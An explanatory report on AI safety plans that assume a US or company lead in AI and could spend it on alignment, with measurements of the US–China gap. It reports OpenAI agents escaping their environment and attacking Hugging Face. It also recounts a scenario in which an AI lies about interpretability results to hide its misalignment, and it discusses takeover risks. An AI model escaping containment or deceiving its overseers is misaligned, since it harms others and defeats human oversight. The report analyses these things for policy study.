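# How large a lead AI safety plans assume, and whether it could be spent on safety

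## What a lead is and why plans want to spend it

In AI policy, a lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next in building the most capable AI systems. Several published plans for the arrival of very capable AI depend on a lead. In these plans, one company, or the United States as a whole, is months or years ahead when AI becomes dangerous, and can then slow down, work on safety and still arrive first. This is usually called spending, or "burning", the lead.

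These plans concern companies that train large AI models and sell access to them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. The frontier is the highest level of capability that any developer has reached at a given date. Alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend, has not kept pace with the frontier. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had by then paused parts of its frontier development, after its own agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

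The period that most worries the authors of these plans is takeoff, in which AI does much of AI research and progress speeds up as a result. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the feedback loop a simple form in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Past a point that Bostrom named the crossover, the system contributes more than its developers and the rest of the world combined, so every improvement adds to the effort behind the next. In one of his illustrations, capability doubles every 18 months before the crossover. The first doubling after it takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within about 18 months. Much of that speed comes from assuming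 that improvement gets easier in proportion to capability. If the difficulty stays constant and the system supplies all the effort, capability grows at an ordinary exponential rate, though the doubling time could still be short.

Under an acceleration of this kind, developers would have months to find and fix problems that might have taken years to surface at the old pace. Bostrom thought that a takeoff lasting months or years would give people some chance to respond, but little time to analyse the situation or test different approaches. Extra months would therefore matter a great deal, and there are two reasons to want them late in development. OpenAI said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, which suggests that researchers would learn more from a month with a system close to the dangerous one than from a month with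 a much earlier one. AI systems that can do research could also do far more alignment work in a month than human staff can, if people can trust them.

### Lead, lag and catch-up time

The leader is the developer or country at the frontier, and the follower is the one closest behind. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957 and the United States put one in orbit early in 1958, so the Soviet lead was about four months. Bostrom collected six such races between the superpowers and called the gaps very approximate.

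| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
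| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Each number in the last column is a lag, the months between the leader reaching a level and the follower reaching the same level. An observer can know the lag only once the follower has reached that level.

Someone deciding whether to slow down needs to know the catch-up time, which is how many months the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped now. The catch-up time can differ from the most recent lag. When the United States tested its fusion bomb in November 1952, the most recent lag on record was the 49 months the Soviet Union had taken to match the American fission bomb. The Soviet Union had a comparable fusion bomb about 36 months after the American test. If the Americans had stopped on the day of their test and the Soviet programme had continued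 at the same pace, the catch-up time would have been about 36 months, and an American planner who relied on the old lag would have overestimated it by about 13 months.

Both quantities also depend on what counts as the same level. Bostrom's table dates the Soviet fusion bomb to 1953, when the Soviet Union tested a less powerful design, but his figure of 36 months fits 1955, when it tested a two-stage bomb like the American one. The Soviet Union was nine months behind if the 1953 test counts, and three years behind if only the 1955 test does. Bostrom expected software to be even harder to compare, because developers release it in instalments and rival systems seldom have the same functions.

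The national lead is the best US developer's margin over the best Chinese one, while the company lead is one company's margin over the next company anywhere. If GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is taken as the frontier for illustration, OpenAI's company lead lasts until any other developer matches the model, including a US rival. The national lead lasts until a Chinese developer does. So when the leader is American, its company lead cannot be longer than the national lead and may be much shorter. An estimate of the gap between the United States and China is therefore a poor guide to how long a single American company could wait without losing its lead.

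### The argument in five premises

Put as an argument, the case for relying on a lead has five premises:

1. One developer or country has a lead.
2. The lead lasts until the dangerous period, when time for safety is worth most.
3. Its holder can slow down or stop without being overtaken.
4. Its holder chooses to do so.
5. The time produces safety that would not otherwise have existed.

The plan needs all five. If rivals have closed the lead by the time AI automates research, there is nothing to spend. If the lead is only a few weeks long, a leader that pauses for half a year loses its place to a rival, possibly a less careful one. A leader with a long enough lead may still keep racing, for profit or for fear of a rival whose progress it has overestimated. And a leader that stops gains nothing if its researchers have no promising safety work to do in that time, or cannot tell whether the work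 succeeded.

All five premises have to be true, so moderate doubts about each one add up. If, for illustration, each has an 80 percent chance of being true given that the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent. Evidence for one premise, such as a measurement showing that a lead exists today, does not make the others more likely.

A developer can spend a lead on safety without halting completely. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) lists what developers in a race are likely to cut: investment in safety research, delays to install and test control methods, and control methods that take a lot of computation or hamper performance. A developer that is ahead can use some of its lead for these measures. Nick Marsh makes the same point about countries in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a 2025 guest post on the blog of the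 AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He argues that a larger American lead could let the United States put a greater share of its resources into safety and remain ahead.

In the simplest case, the follower's speed does not change, and the lead shrinks by the time the leader loses. A leader 12 months ahead that stops for 9 months keeps a 3-month lead. If it instead works at half speed for those 9 months, it loses 4.5 months and keeps 7.5.

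The condition about the follower's speed is often false. A follower that doubles its speed covers the 12 months of ground in 6, so it overtakes the leader well before a 9-month pause ends. Even a follower that speeds up by only one third catches up just as the pause ends. Such a speed-up could come from AI that automates research, if the follower has it too, or from theft of the leader's work.

The subtraction can also underestimate the lead that remains. Followers move quickly partly because they copy, which Bostrom described as a headwind for the leader. If the leader stops, there is soon nothing new to copy, and the follower may slow down. Bostrom added that a follower too far behind may lose the benefit of imitation because it can no longer use what the leader discovers. RAND, a US policy research organisation, has described a further possibility in which the leader's AI capabilities,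 their use in the economy and the reinvestment of the proceeds reinforce one another, so that an early head start grows over time. The subtraction gives the right answer for a follower moving at a steady pace, but anyone who proposes a 9-month pause on a 12-month lead needs to explain why the pace would stay steady.

### Early history of the idea

*Superintelligence* contains most of the parts of the argument, though Bostrom was mainly interested in a different use of a lead. He asked whether the first project to build a superintelligent system might get far enough ahead to dominate the world, which he called a decisive strategic advantage. From the races in the table, he concluded that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important technologies, and he compared that range with the length of takeoff. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project almost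 certainly finishes before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects probably go through it at the same time. For lengths in between, either could happen.

In his example of the middle case, a project takes nine months to go from human-level AI to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, and its nearest rival is six months behind. The leader reaches superintelligence in month 12, and the rival reaches the crossover only in month 15. The lead stays at six months throughout, but by the end the difference in capability is enormous.

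Spending a lead on safety comes up later in the book, in a discussion of whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software. Bostrom imagined a frontrunner six months ahead whose first emulations are cooperative, patient and concerned with safety. Running at 100,000 times human speed, they could work on the problem of controlling AI for fifty thousand subjective years before a competitor's emulations appeared. He assumed that these workers were trustworthy. Plans that give the work to automated AI researchers have to establish that the researchers can be trusted, when their alignment is what is in doubt.

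Bostrom also explained why a developer without a lead might neglect safety. In a model he presented, each team's performance is its capability minus what it gives up to take precautions, and the best performer builds the first AI. If all teams are equally capable, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins. In equilibrium, where no team gains by changing course alone, no team takes any precautions. The pressure eases as differences in capability come to matter more, because a little extra risk is less likely to change the order of the race. A team that knows it is ahead therefore knows it has some room for precautions. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) warned that openness about source code and science could tighten the race until no team could win while using a safety method that causes delay.

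The model drew objections early on. *Superintelligence 28*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, points out that a team which wins with an unsafe AI may win nothing, so a race should often lead to less safety than one would want, but still some. In the same notes, Miles Brundage doubted that safety and capability are separate investments. Customers may reward careful companies, and systems that work closely with people may need to be safe in order to be useful. To the extent he is right, a developer can do some safety work without giving up any of its lead. It needs to spend its lead only on safety work that takes time away from capability and that customers will not pay for.

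In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, the company said it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements, and gave a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years as a typical trigger.

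Under the clause, the follower gives way, and the leader gains time because a rival has left the race. OpenAI did not promise to spend a lead of its own by slowing down, and the same document says that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective. The clause also doesn't help against a rival that OpenAI considers careless or hostile, which is the kind of rival that makes a leader afraid to pause.

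Later plans make the leader responsible. By 2025 the idea had a name. Marsh described a "Plan B", or "burn the lead", in which the US government, without a strong international agreement, helps to build a robust lead of at least a year over China and then uses it up on automated alignment research. He considered this considerably worse than an agreement between the two countries to slow down.

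## The plans that count on a lead, and the size each assumes

Marsh's minimum is a one-year lead over China. Other authors have counted on leads of between two months and three years, and some of them meant the lead of a single company rather than a country. The long leads appear in plans that give the US government a large role, and the short ones in plans that leave the decision to a company.

### Leads held by the United States

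In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that the United States and its allies needed a "healthy lead" over China for the sake of safety. He expected the US government to recognise the technology's importance in about 2027 and to build AGI in a national project. Developers at the time shaped their models' behaviour largely by training them on people's ratings of their answers, which Aschenbrenner thought would stop working once models became superhuman. He wanted a healthy lead to give researchers time to find ways of aligning somewhat superhuman models and to automate alignment research.

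He thought the lead was insecure because China could be competitive and Chinese espionage threatened both the trained parameters of American models and the secret methods used to build them.

Marsh's Plan B relies on a one-year lead, which the US government would create by coordinating the projects that will cooperate and sabotaging those that will not, such as Chinese ones. The developers would race until they had built the most capable AGIs that people can still control, then stop and put those AGIs to work on alignment. The plan's success therefore depends less on today's gap than on whether coordination and sabotage could widen it to a year.

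A single company could not carry out this plan, because its own lead may be much shorter than the national lead. The full year is available only if every American company near the frontier slows down together, and the government is the obvious body to ensure that they do.

Marsh himself argued against relying on Plan B, mainly because he could not see how the race would end. The United States might use AI that it controls to gain a decisive advantage, then impose its will on China and the rest of the world. It might hand control early to superhuman AIs, which could be misaligned, to gain that advantage more easily. China might see either of these coming and escalate, risking a world war. The two countries might strike a deal late in the race, when more is at stake and years of hostile chip production have made compliance harder to check.

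He also objected that leaders could claim the strategy required exclusive access to the best models, which would make it easier for them to amass power. Sabotaging rivals, he argued, would also give the United States much less time than a deal with them. He thought his Plan A, an international agreement to slow takeoff, would roughly halve existential risk compared with Plan B, but that it was the least likely of his four plans to happen.

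A longer lead may even make such an agreement harder to reach. If both countries already want a deal, making the race safer for the United States reduces the range of terms both would accept. But if the United States wants a deal and China is stalling, a stronger American position could persuade China to negotiate. Marsh was therefore unsure whether policies that widen the American lead do good or harm overall.

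*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses the same letters for a similar set of five plans, A to E. Each plan requires less political will and provides less time than the one before. Plan A depends on strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff. Because that cooperation provides the time, Plan A doesn't need a lead. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years for focused safety work.

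Plans C to E assume much less. In Plan C the leading company has a lead of two to nine months. In Plan D the company's management gives little support, and a small internal team uses limited computing power to reduce the risk. In Plan E almost nobody works on the problem, and the main task is to create the political will for one of the other plans.

Greenblatt estimated the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and they cannot be used to work out how much an extra month of lead would reduce the risk, because the plans differ in political support and computing power as well as in time. Greenblatt recommended putting most effort into Plans C and D, which offer at most nine months of lead.

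### Leads held by one company

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has a fictional American company called OpenBrain in the lead. Early in the story, the other companies are 3 to 9 months behind it. OpenBrain is racing against its American competitors and DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company, and concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research.

Later in the story, OpenBrain's researchers discover that their AI has lied to them about the results of interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings. They suspect that it lied because the finished research could expose its misalignment. The news leaks and causes an outcry. OpenBrain must then choose between continuing at full speed and going back to a less capable model, and *AI 2027* has a separate ending for each choice. Earlier models also lied to people, but they would be less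 dangerous to work with because they did not systematically plot to gain power.

In AI 2027, China is "only a few months behind" when OpenBrain has to decide whether to slow down. If the gap were three months and DeepCent kept its pace, OpenBrain could stop for three months, or work at half speed for six, before DeepCent caught up. AI 2027 gives OpenBrain this lead as part of the story, but does not assume the company will use it to slow down. The evidence of misalignment is frightening but speculative, and the company leaders and senior defence officials who make the decision would lose a great deal of power by slowing down.

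Greenblatt's Plan C gives the leading company a similar margin of two to nine months. Greenblatt expected the company to use that time to work on misalignment and to aim for a quick and possibly "janky" handoff, in which people pass the work to AI systems and stop directing it closely. The staff therefore do not have to solve alignment for good before the lead runs out, but they do have to produce AI systems that they can trust to continue the work, and judge correctly that the systems deserve that trust.

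Marsh also described a Plan C, in which one or more companies that are somewhat concerned about alignment run the race with little government involvement. They gather as much computing power as they can and speed up so that they have time to spend on alignment later. He did not say how large a lead this would produce. He considered the plan even worse than Plan B, because without government oversight at least one company seemed extremely likely to rush ahead and build a misaligned superintelligence.

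Speeding up in order to slow down later can make sense. Suppose a company is 24 months from a dangerous level of capability and its nearest rival is 27 months from it. At its ordinary pace, the company arrives in month 24 and can wait three months before the rival catches up. If it works a third faster, it arrives in month 18 and can wait nine months. The rival still arrives in month 27, so the company gains no time overall, but it spends more of the 27 months with a model close to the dangerous level, when safety work may be most productive.

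This calculation assumes the rival's arrival date stays the same. A rival that copies the leader will probably arrive earlier when the leader speeds up. In that case the leader has brought the danger forward and gained less waiting time than it expected.

The AI Futures Project's later AI 2040 plans involve a similar trade-off over when to slow down. In their version of Plan C, as *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* explains it, the company normally pauses only once its AI is capable enough for a handoff. The roadmap acknowledges that getting there probably brings a substantial risk of AI takeover. The argument for accepting some of that risk is that the company then has more time to make the handoff itself safe. A company with a large lead is one of the exceptions and might slow down differently.

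### A slowdown no longer than the lead over China

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for an industry-wide slowdown. One reason was that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. Another was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

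He hoped to gain "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability". He believed developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they used that time to advance alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists better-run operations, alignment, interpretability, and longer testing as uses for the time. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He described current models as an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well.

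Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, not that they would halt training or technical progress. Outside evaluators with employee-like access would check that they had done so. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult and need government support. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

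Amodei tied how much democracies can slow down on their own to the national lead. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, explained the rule in *The Race to What?* (2026). American companies are some distance ahead of developers linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and if democracies give up more than that distance, the Chinese developers could take the lead. In the passage Bauschard quoted, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He expected the Chinese projects to run alignment risks that US companies are careful to prevent. Even if they avoided those risks, he thought, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

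Under this rule, the extra year or two has to fit within the lead, unless China slows down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about 6 to 7 months behind. If Chinese developers kept their pace, a one-year delay would exceed that lead by 5 or 6 months, and a two-year delay by 17 or 18.

The United States may have more room to slow down than its lead in months suggests. ChinaTalk argued that if American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to learn from, so the United States would lose less ground than people expect. Parrack (2026) argued in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which matters more than a research lead of a few months.

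Even a slowdown that fits the rule could use up the whole lead of the American companies. The best American and Chinese models would then reach critical levels of capability at the same time, and the United States would have no lead left to use if a serious problem appeared during the most dangerous period.

Amodei wanted to lengthen the lead as well as spend it. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reported that he called for restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against smuggling and remote access to data centres, and better protection against model theft. He believed these measures could widen the American lead over the next three to five years. Anthropic had likewise written, in its scenarios for 2028, that democracies already held a substantial lead in computing power and that their main task was to avoid squandering it. But if Amodei is right that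 AI agents could do enormous damage within a year, much of the benefit from a lead that widens over three to five years may come too late.

Amodei also proposed several levels of agreement with China, Kumari wrote. The least ambitious would ban certain dangerous uses of AI, and a more ambitious one could limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei wanted any agreement either to have strong verification or to be so narrow that breaking it would not give a country an existential military advantage. He thought a broad limit on the rate of AI development would be much harder to achieve, because the incentive to break it could be enormous.

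*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, objected that Amodei asked the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The column relied on a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The model has four inputs: the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the AI, and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize. Depending on these inputs, both players may pause, or both may race. Both may also prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the follower speeds up to overtake it.

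The columnist put Amodei's plan in the last category. In the model, the follower stops sprinting once it believes that a catastrophe would do it more harm. Cutting its chip supply does not have that effect. The columnist complained that Amodei had given three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing data about AI incidents with Beijing. If the model is right, the United States could make a slowdown safer by convincing China that the danger is real. This conclusion depends on how well the model's four inputs represent the two governments. The model also treats each country as a single player, although American companies compete with one another.

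Bauschard agreed with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objected that Amodei had not said what a lead consists of. A country can be ahead on benchmarks (standard AI tests) and behind in robotics or manufacturing. Bauschard argued that what matters is a difference in capability that changes what one side can do to the other, and that a lead on a general leaderboard may not provide this.

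He also warned that a very large American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. Marsh feared the same kind of escalation. If they are right, a longer lead gives the United States more time for safety work but also gives China a stronger reason to interfere.

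In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also wrote that a company in the lead has more power to pull its rivals towards safer practices, but that being ahead also accelerates the whole field.

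The next day Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He took Amodei to imply that a slowdown within the United States could probably make the risks very small. Lifland thought that making them very small would take many years, even if the companies sped up safety research with AI as planned, and that the American lead over China was "nowhere near that long". He thought an extra year or two would not be enough to work out with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

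Lifland wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that it was serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. He would turn to Plan B only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race. The United States would then develop AI as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down. He would therefore use the first part of the lead for diplomacy and leave technical safety work under Plan B for later.

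### Plans that need a lead and plans that use one

Some of these plans need a lead of a certain length, and others can use whatever lead there is. Suppose the United States were three months ahead of China, and the leading company two months ahead of the next.

With a lead of three months, the United States would have to quadruple its lead before it could follow Marsh's Plan B or reach the shortest lead in Greenblatt's Plan B. Aschenbrenner would hardly have called three months a healthy lead. The leading company could still follow Greenblatt's Plan C, with the least time that he allowed for it. Amodei's rule would let American companies slow by three months, a quarter of the shortest delay that he hoped for. Lifland would still want a deal with China, but negotiators would have little time before China caught up.

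A measurement showing a short lead therefore counts most against the plans that need a year or more. The plans that use whatever lead exists depend more on how much safety work a company can do in a few months.

Most of these authors also did not base their figures on a measured lead. The year in Marsh's Plan B is a target, the months in *AI 2027* are part of a story, and Greenblatt's ranges describe how much time each plan would have. Amodei came closest to relying on the actual lead, because he made it the limit on how much the democracies could slow down.

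| Plan | Holder of the lead | Assumed lead | Trigger for the slowdown | Use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | United States and its allies, with a national project | A "healthy" lead over China | Approach of superhuman AI | Aligning somewhat superhuman models and automating alignment research |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown choice | OpenBrain, a fictional company | A few months over China | Discovery that the AI lied about interpretability research | Going back to a less capable model |
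| Marsh, Plan B | United States, with its government involved | At least a year, which the plan must create | Reaching the most capable AGIs that people can still control | Automated alignment research |
| Marsh, Plan C | One or more companies | No figure | Left open | Alignment work |
| Greenblatt, Plan B | United States, with its government securing the lead | 1 to 3 years | Enough political will in government | Focused safety work |
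| Greenblatt, Plan C | Leading company | 2 to 9 months | Enough will within the company | Work on misalignment, then a quick handoff |
| Amodei | American companies together | The actual lead over China, with a hoped-for delay of a year or two | Faster AI progress and the Hugging Face attack | Alignment, interpretability and testing |
| Lifland, Plan B as a fallback | United States | The actual lead over China, far short of the many years needed | Failure of talks with China | Developing AI as slowly as possible without losing to China |

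## How the lead is measured and how large it has been

Amodei would let democracies slow down by no more than their actual lead over China, so applying his rule requires measuring that lead. Several organisations have published measurements, and their 2026 figures range from no lead to about nine months. Some compare American models with Chinese ones. Others compare closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private, with open-weight models, whose developers publish them so that anyone can run and modify the models. The two comparisons overlap heavily because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. Neither comparison measures how far one American company is ahead of the next.

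### Matching models by date

To express a lead in months, an analyst needs a score that puts older and newer models on one scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, described how it works. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 percent, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. The index assumes that

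predicted benchmark score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A statistical fit then finds the capability value for each model that best reproduces all its results. Models do not have to take every test, and a high mark on an easy test counts for less than the same mark on a hard one. On this scale GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150.

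Measuring the lag then takes three steps:

1. Take a frontier model and its score.
2. Go through the follower's models in order of release until one reaches that score.
3. Count the months between the two releases.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI found that the first Chinese model to pass it came out 14 months later, in May 2024. The lag was shorter for later models. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and according to the scores in Epoch AI's tables, the Beijing startup Moonshot AI had passed it with Kimi K2.5 by January 2026, about nine months later. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K2.6, passed GPT-5 in April 2026, eight months after OpenAI released GPT-5.

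Until a follower matches the leader's level, the method gives only a lower bound on the lag. When Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models around the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which was then about eight months old, so the lag would be at least eight months. Averaging only the completed matches leaves out the lags that are still growing, which are the longest ones if the follower is falling further behind.

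A more recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. scaling01 put it at about 161 on the ECI scale. Late in 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* predicted that China would have an equally capable model within months. If no Chinese developer had matched Mythos by then, China's lag at that level of capability was already at least half a year.

For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last date on which the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The time since that date is the gap for the day. It grows by one day every day until Chinese developers release a better model, and then it drops. The gap has averaged 7 months, with a minimum of 4 months and a maximum of 14, reached just before a Chinese model matched GPT-4.

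Much of the range from 4 to 14 therefore comes from the timing of releases. The measured lead is usually near the top of the range the day before a strong Chinese release and near the bottom the day after, though the two countries' abilities have barely changed.

The daily count can also give a shorter lag than the three steps do for the same model. Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, which is above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). It is eight months behind if the count starts at the release of GPT-5, and five months behind if it starts when Gemini 3 Pro took the frontier past 151.6. American developers presumably became able to build a model at 151.6 at some point between the two releases, so the best answer is a range of five to eight months. Methods that report opposite ends of this range will differ even if they use the same scores.

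### Government tests

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that evaluates AI models, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. It was the most capable Chinese model the office had tested, and CAISI (2026) found it about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI used a simpler method related to the ECI's. It gave each model a capability level θ and each test question a difficulty δ, and assumed a model answers a question correctly with probability σ(θ − δ). It estimated these values from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each field counted equally. CAISI then drew a trend line through each country's frontier models and measured the lead as the horizontal distance between the lines.

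On CAISI's scale, a 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were therefore about 12 times as high. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

A later CAISI evaluation found a shorter lag of six months. It judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Z.ai claimed that the model's capability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in April and May 2026. By that account, the lag was only one or two months.

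The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that also tests models, compared models on cybersecurity tasks. NDTV reported in July 2026 that the institute estimated GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were level with closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, an article in The Decoder, dates the older range to the start of 2025. Either way, the gap on these tasks had shrunk by about two or three months.

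### Why an eight-point gap can be a four-month lag

Epoch AI's comparisons of open-weight and closed models give some of the shortest lags. It found that the best open-weight model was an average of three months behind the best closed one from January 2023 to October 2025, and four months behind from 1 January to 28 May 2026. In the 2026 period, the best open-weight model also scored an average of 8 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

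A four-month lead and an 8-point lead look inconsistent. Epoch compared 8 points to the difference between GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The frontier took about eight months to gain 8 points, so a follower 8 points behind might seem to be eight months behind.

Part of the explanation is that the frontier rises in jumps. After GPT-5, the top score stayed close to 150 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in the middle of November, then climbed about 8 points in five months. Epoch measures a model's lag from the last day on which the top score was no higher than that model's. It would therefore put an open model that scored 150 in late April 2026 five months behind, although GPT-5 had reached that score eight months earlier.

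The rest comes from Epoch's rule for when one model has caught up with another. ECI scores have a margin of error of several points, so Epoch resamples the benchmark results many times and refits the index each time. If the open model beats an older frontier model in at least 5 percent of these refits, Epoch counts it as having caught up. An open model can therefore count as level with a closed model that is very probably better. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

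Six months is the better figure to compare with the other estimates, because the 5 percent rule resolves nearly every doubt in the follower's favor. A planner who worries more about overestimating the lead than underestimating it might still prefer four months.

The rule may also help explain why Epoch's national figure, an average of seven months, is so much longer than the three months it found for open-weight models over nearly the same years. Another likely reason is that some strong open-weight models of that period, such as Meta's Llama series, were American, so they count as followers in the comparison between open and closed models but not in the one between countries.

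### Kimi K3 and the estimates that followed

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by Arena, a company that ranks models by people's preferences. Until then, American officials and companies had taken comfort in estimates that the US led by 6 to 12 months. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 Sol a week earlier, and Fable 5 was 37 days old, so matching them in every area would have meant a lag of about a month or less.

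In the results Moonshot published for 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 pointed out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, meaning tasks a model carries out over many steps. None tested cybersecurity, biology or long documents, and none was a serious test of mathematics. In Epoch's early results on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematical problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The article concluded that Kimi K3 had reached the frontier in coding but not overall.

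Scaling01 then measured the lag with two indexes:

| Index | Lag from the nearest American models | Lag from trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| ECI, with a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

The ECI bracket comes from Kimi K3 scoring between two American models, GPT-5.3 Codex from early February and GPT-5.4 Pro from early March. The first column also shows the lag just after a strong Chinese release, when it tends to be shortest. The trend lines smooth out such moments, but they would also hide a real break in the trend.

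The company Artificial Analysis calculates its index by averaging selected tests with fixed weights, and agentic work and short coding problems make up 58 percent of it. Scaling01 considered the index a measure of everyday usefulness. ECI better reflects strength on hard problems, which probably matters more to a plan concerned with AI automating research. Coding also matters to such a plan, and Kimi K3 was close to the best American models at coding. A single figure for general capability can therefore hide a much shorter lag in the skill that matters most.

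Kimi K3 was much further behind on cybersecurity, which UK AISI and CAISI tested together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 software vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

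The two institutes called the results preliminary and did not state the lead in months. They had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures what each model can do. The public versions of the American models would refuse some of these tasks. The simulated network also had no defenders.

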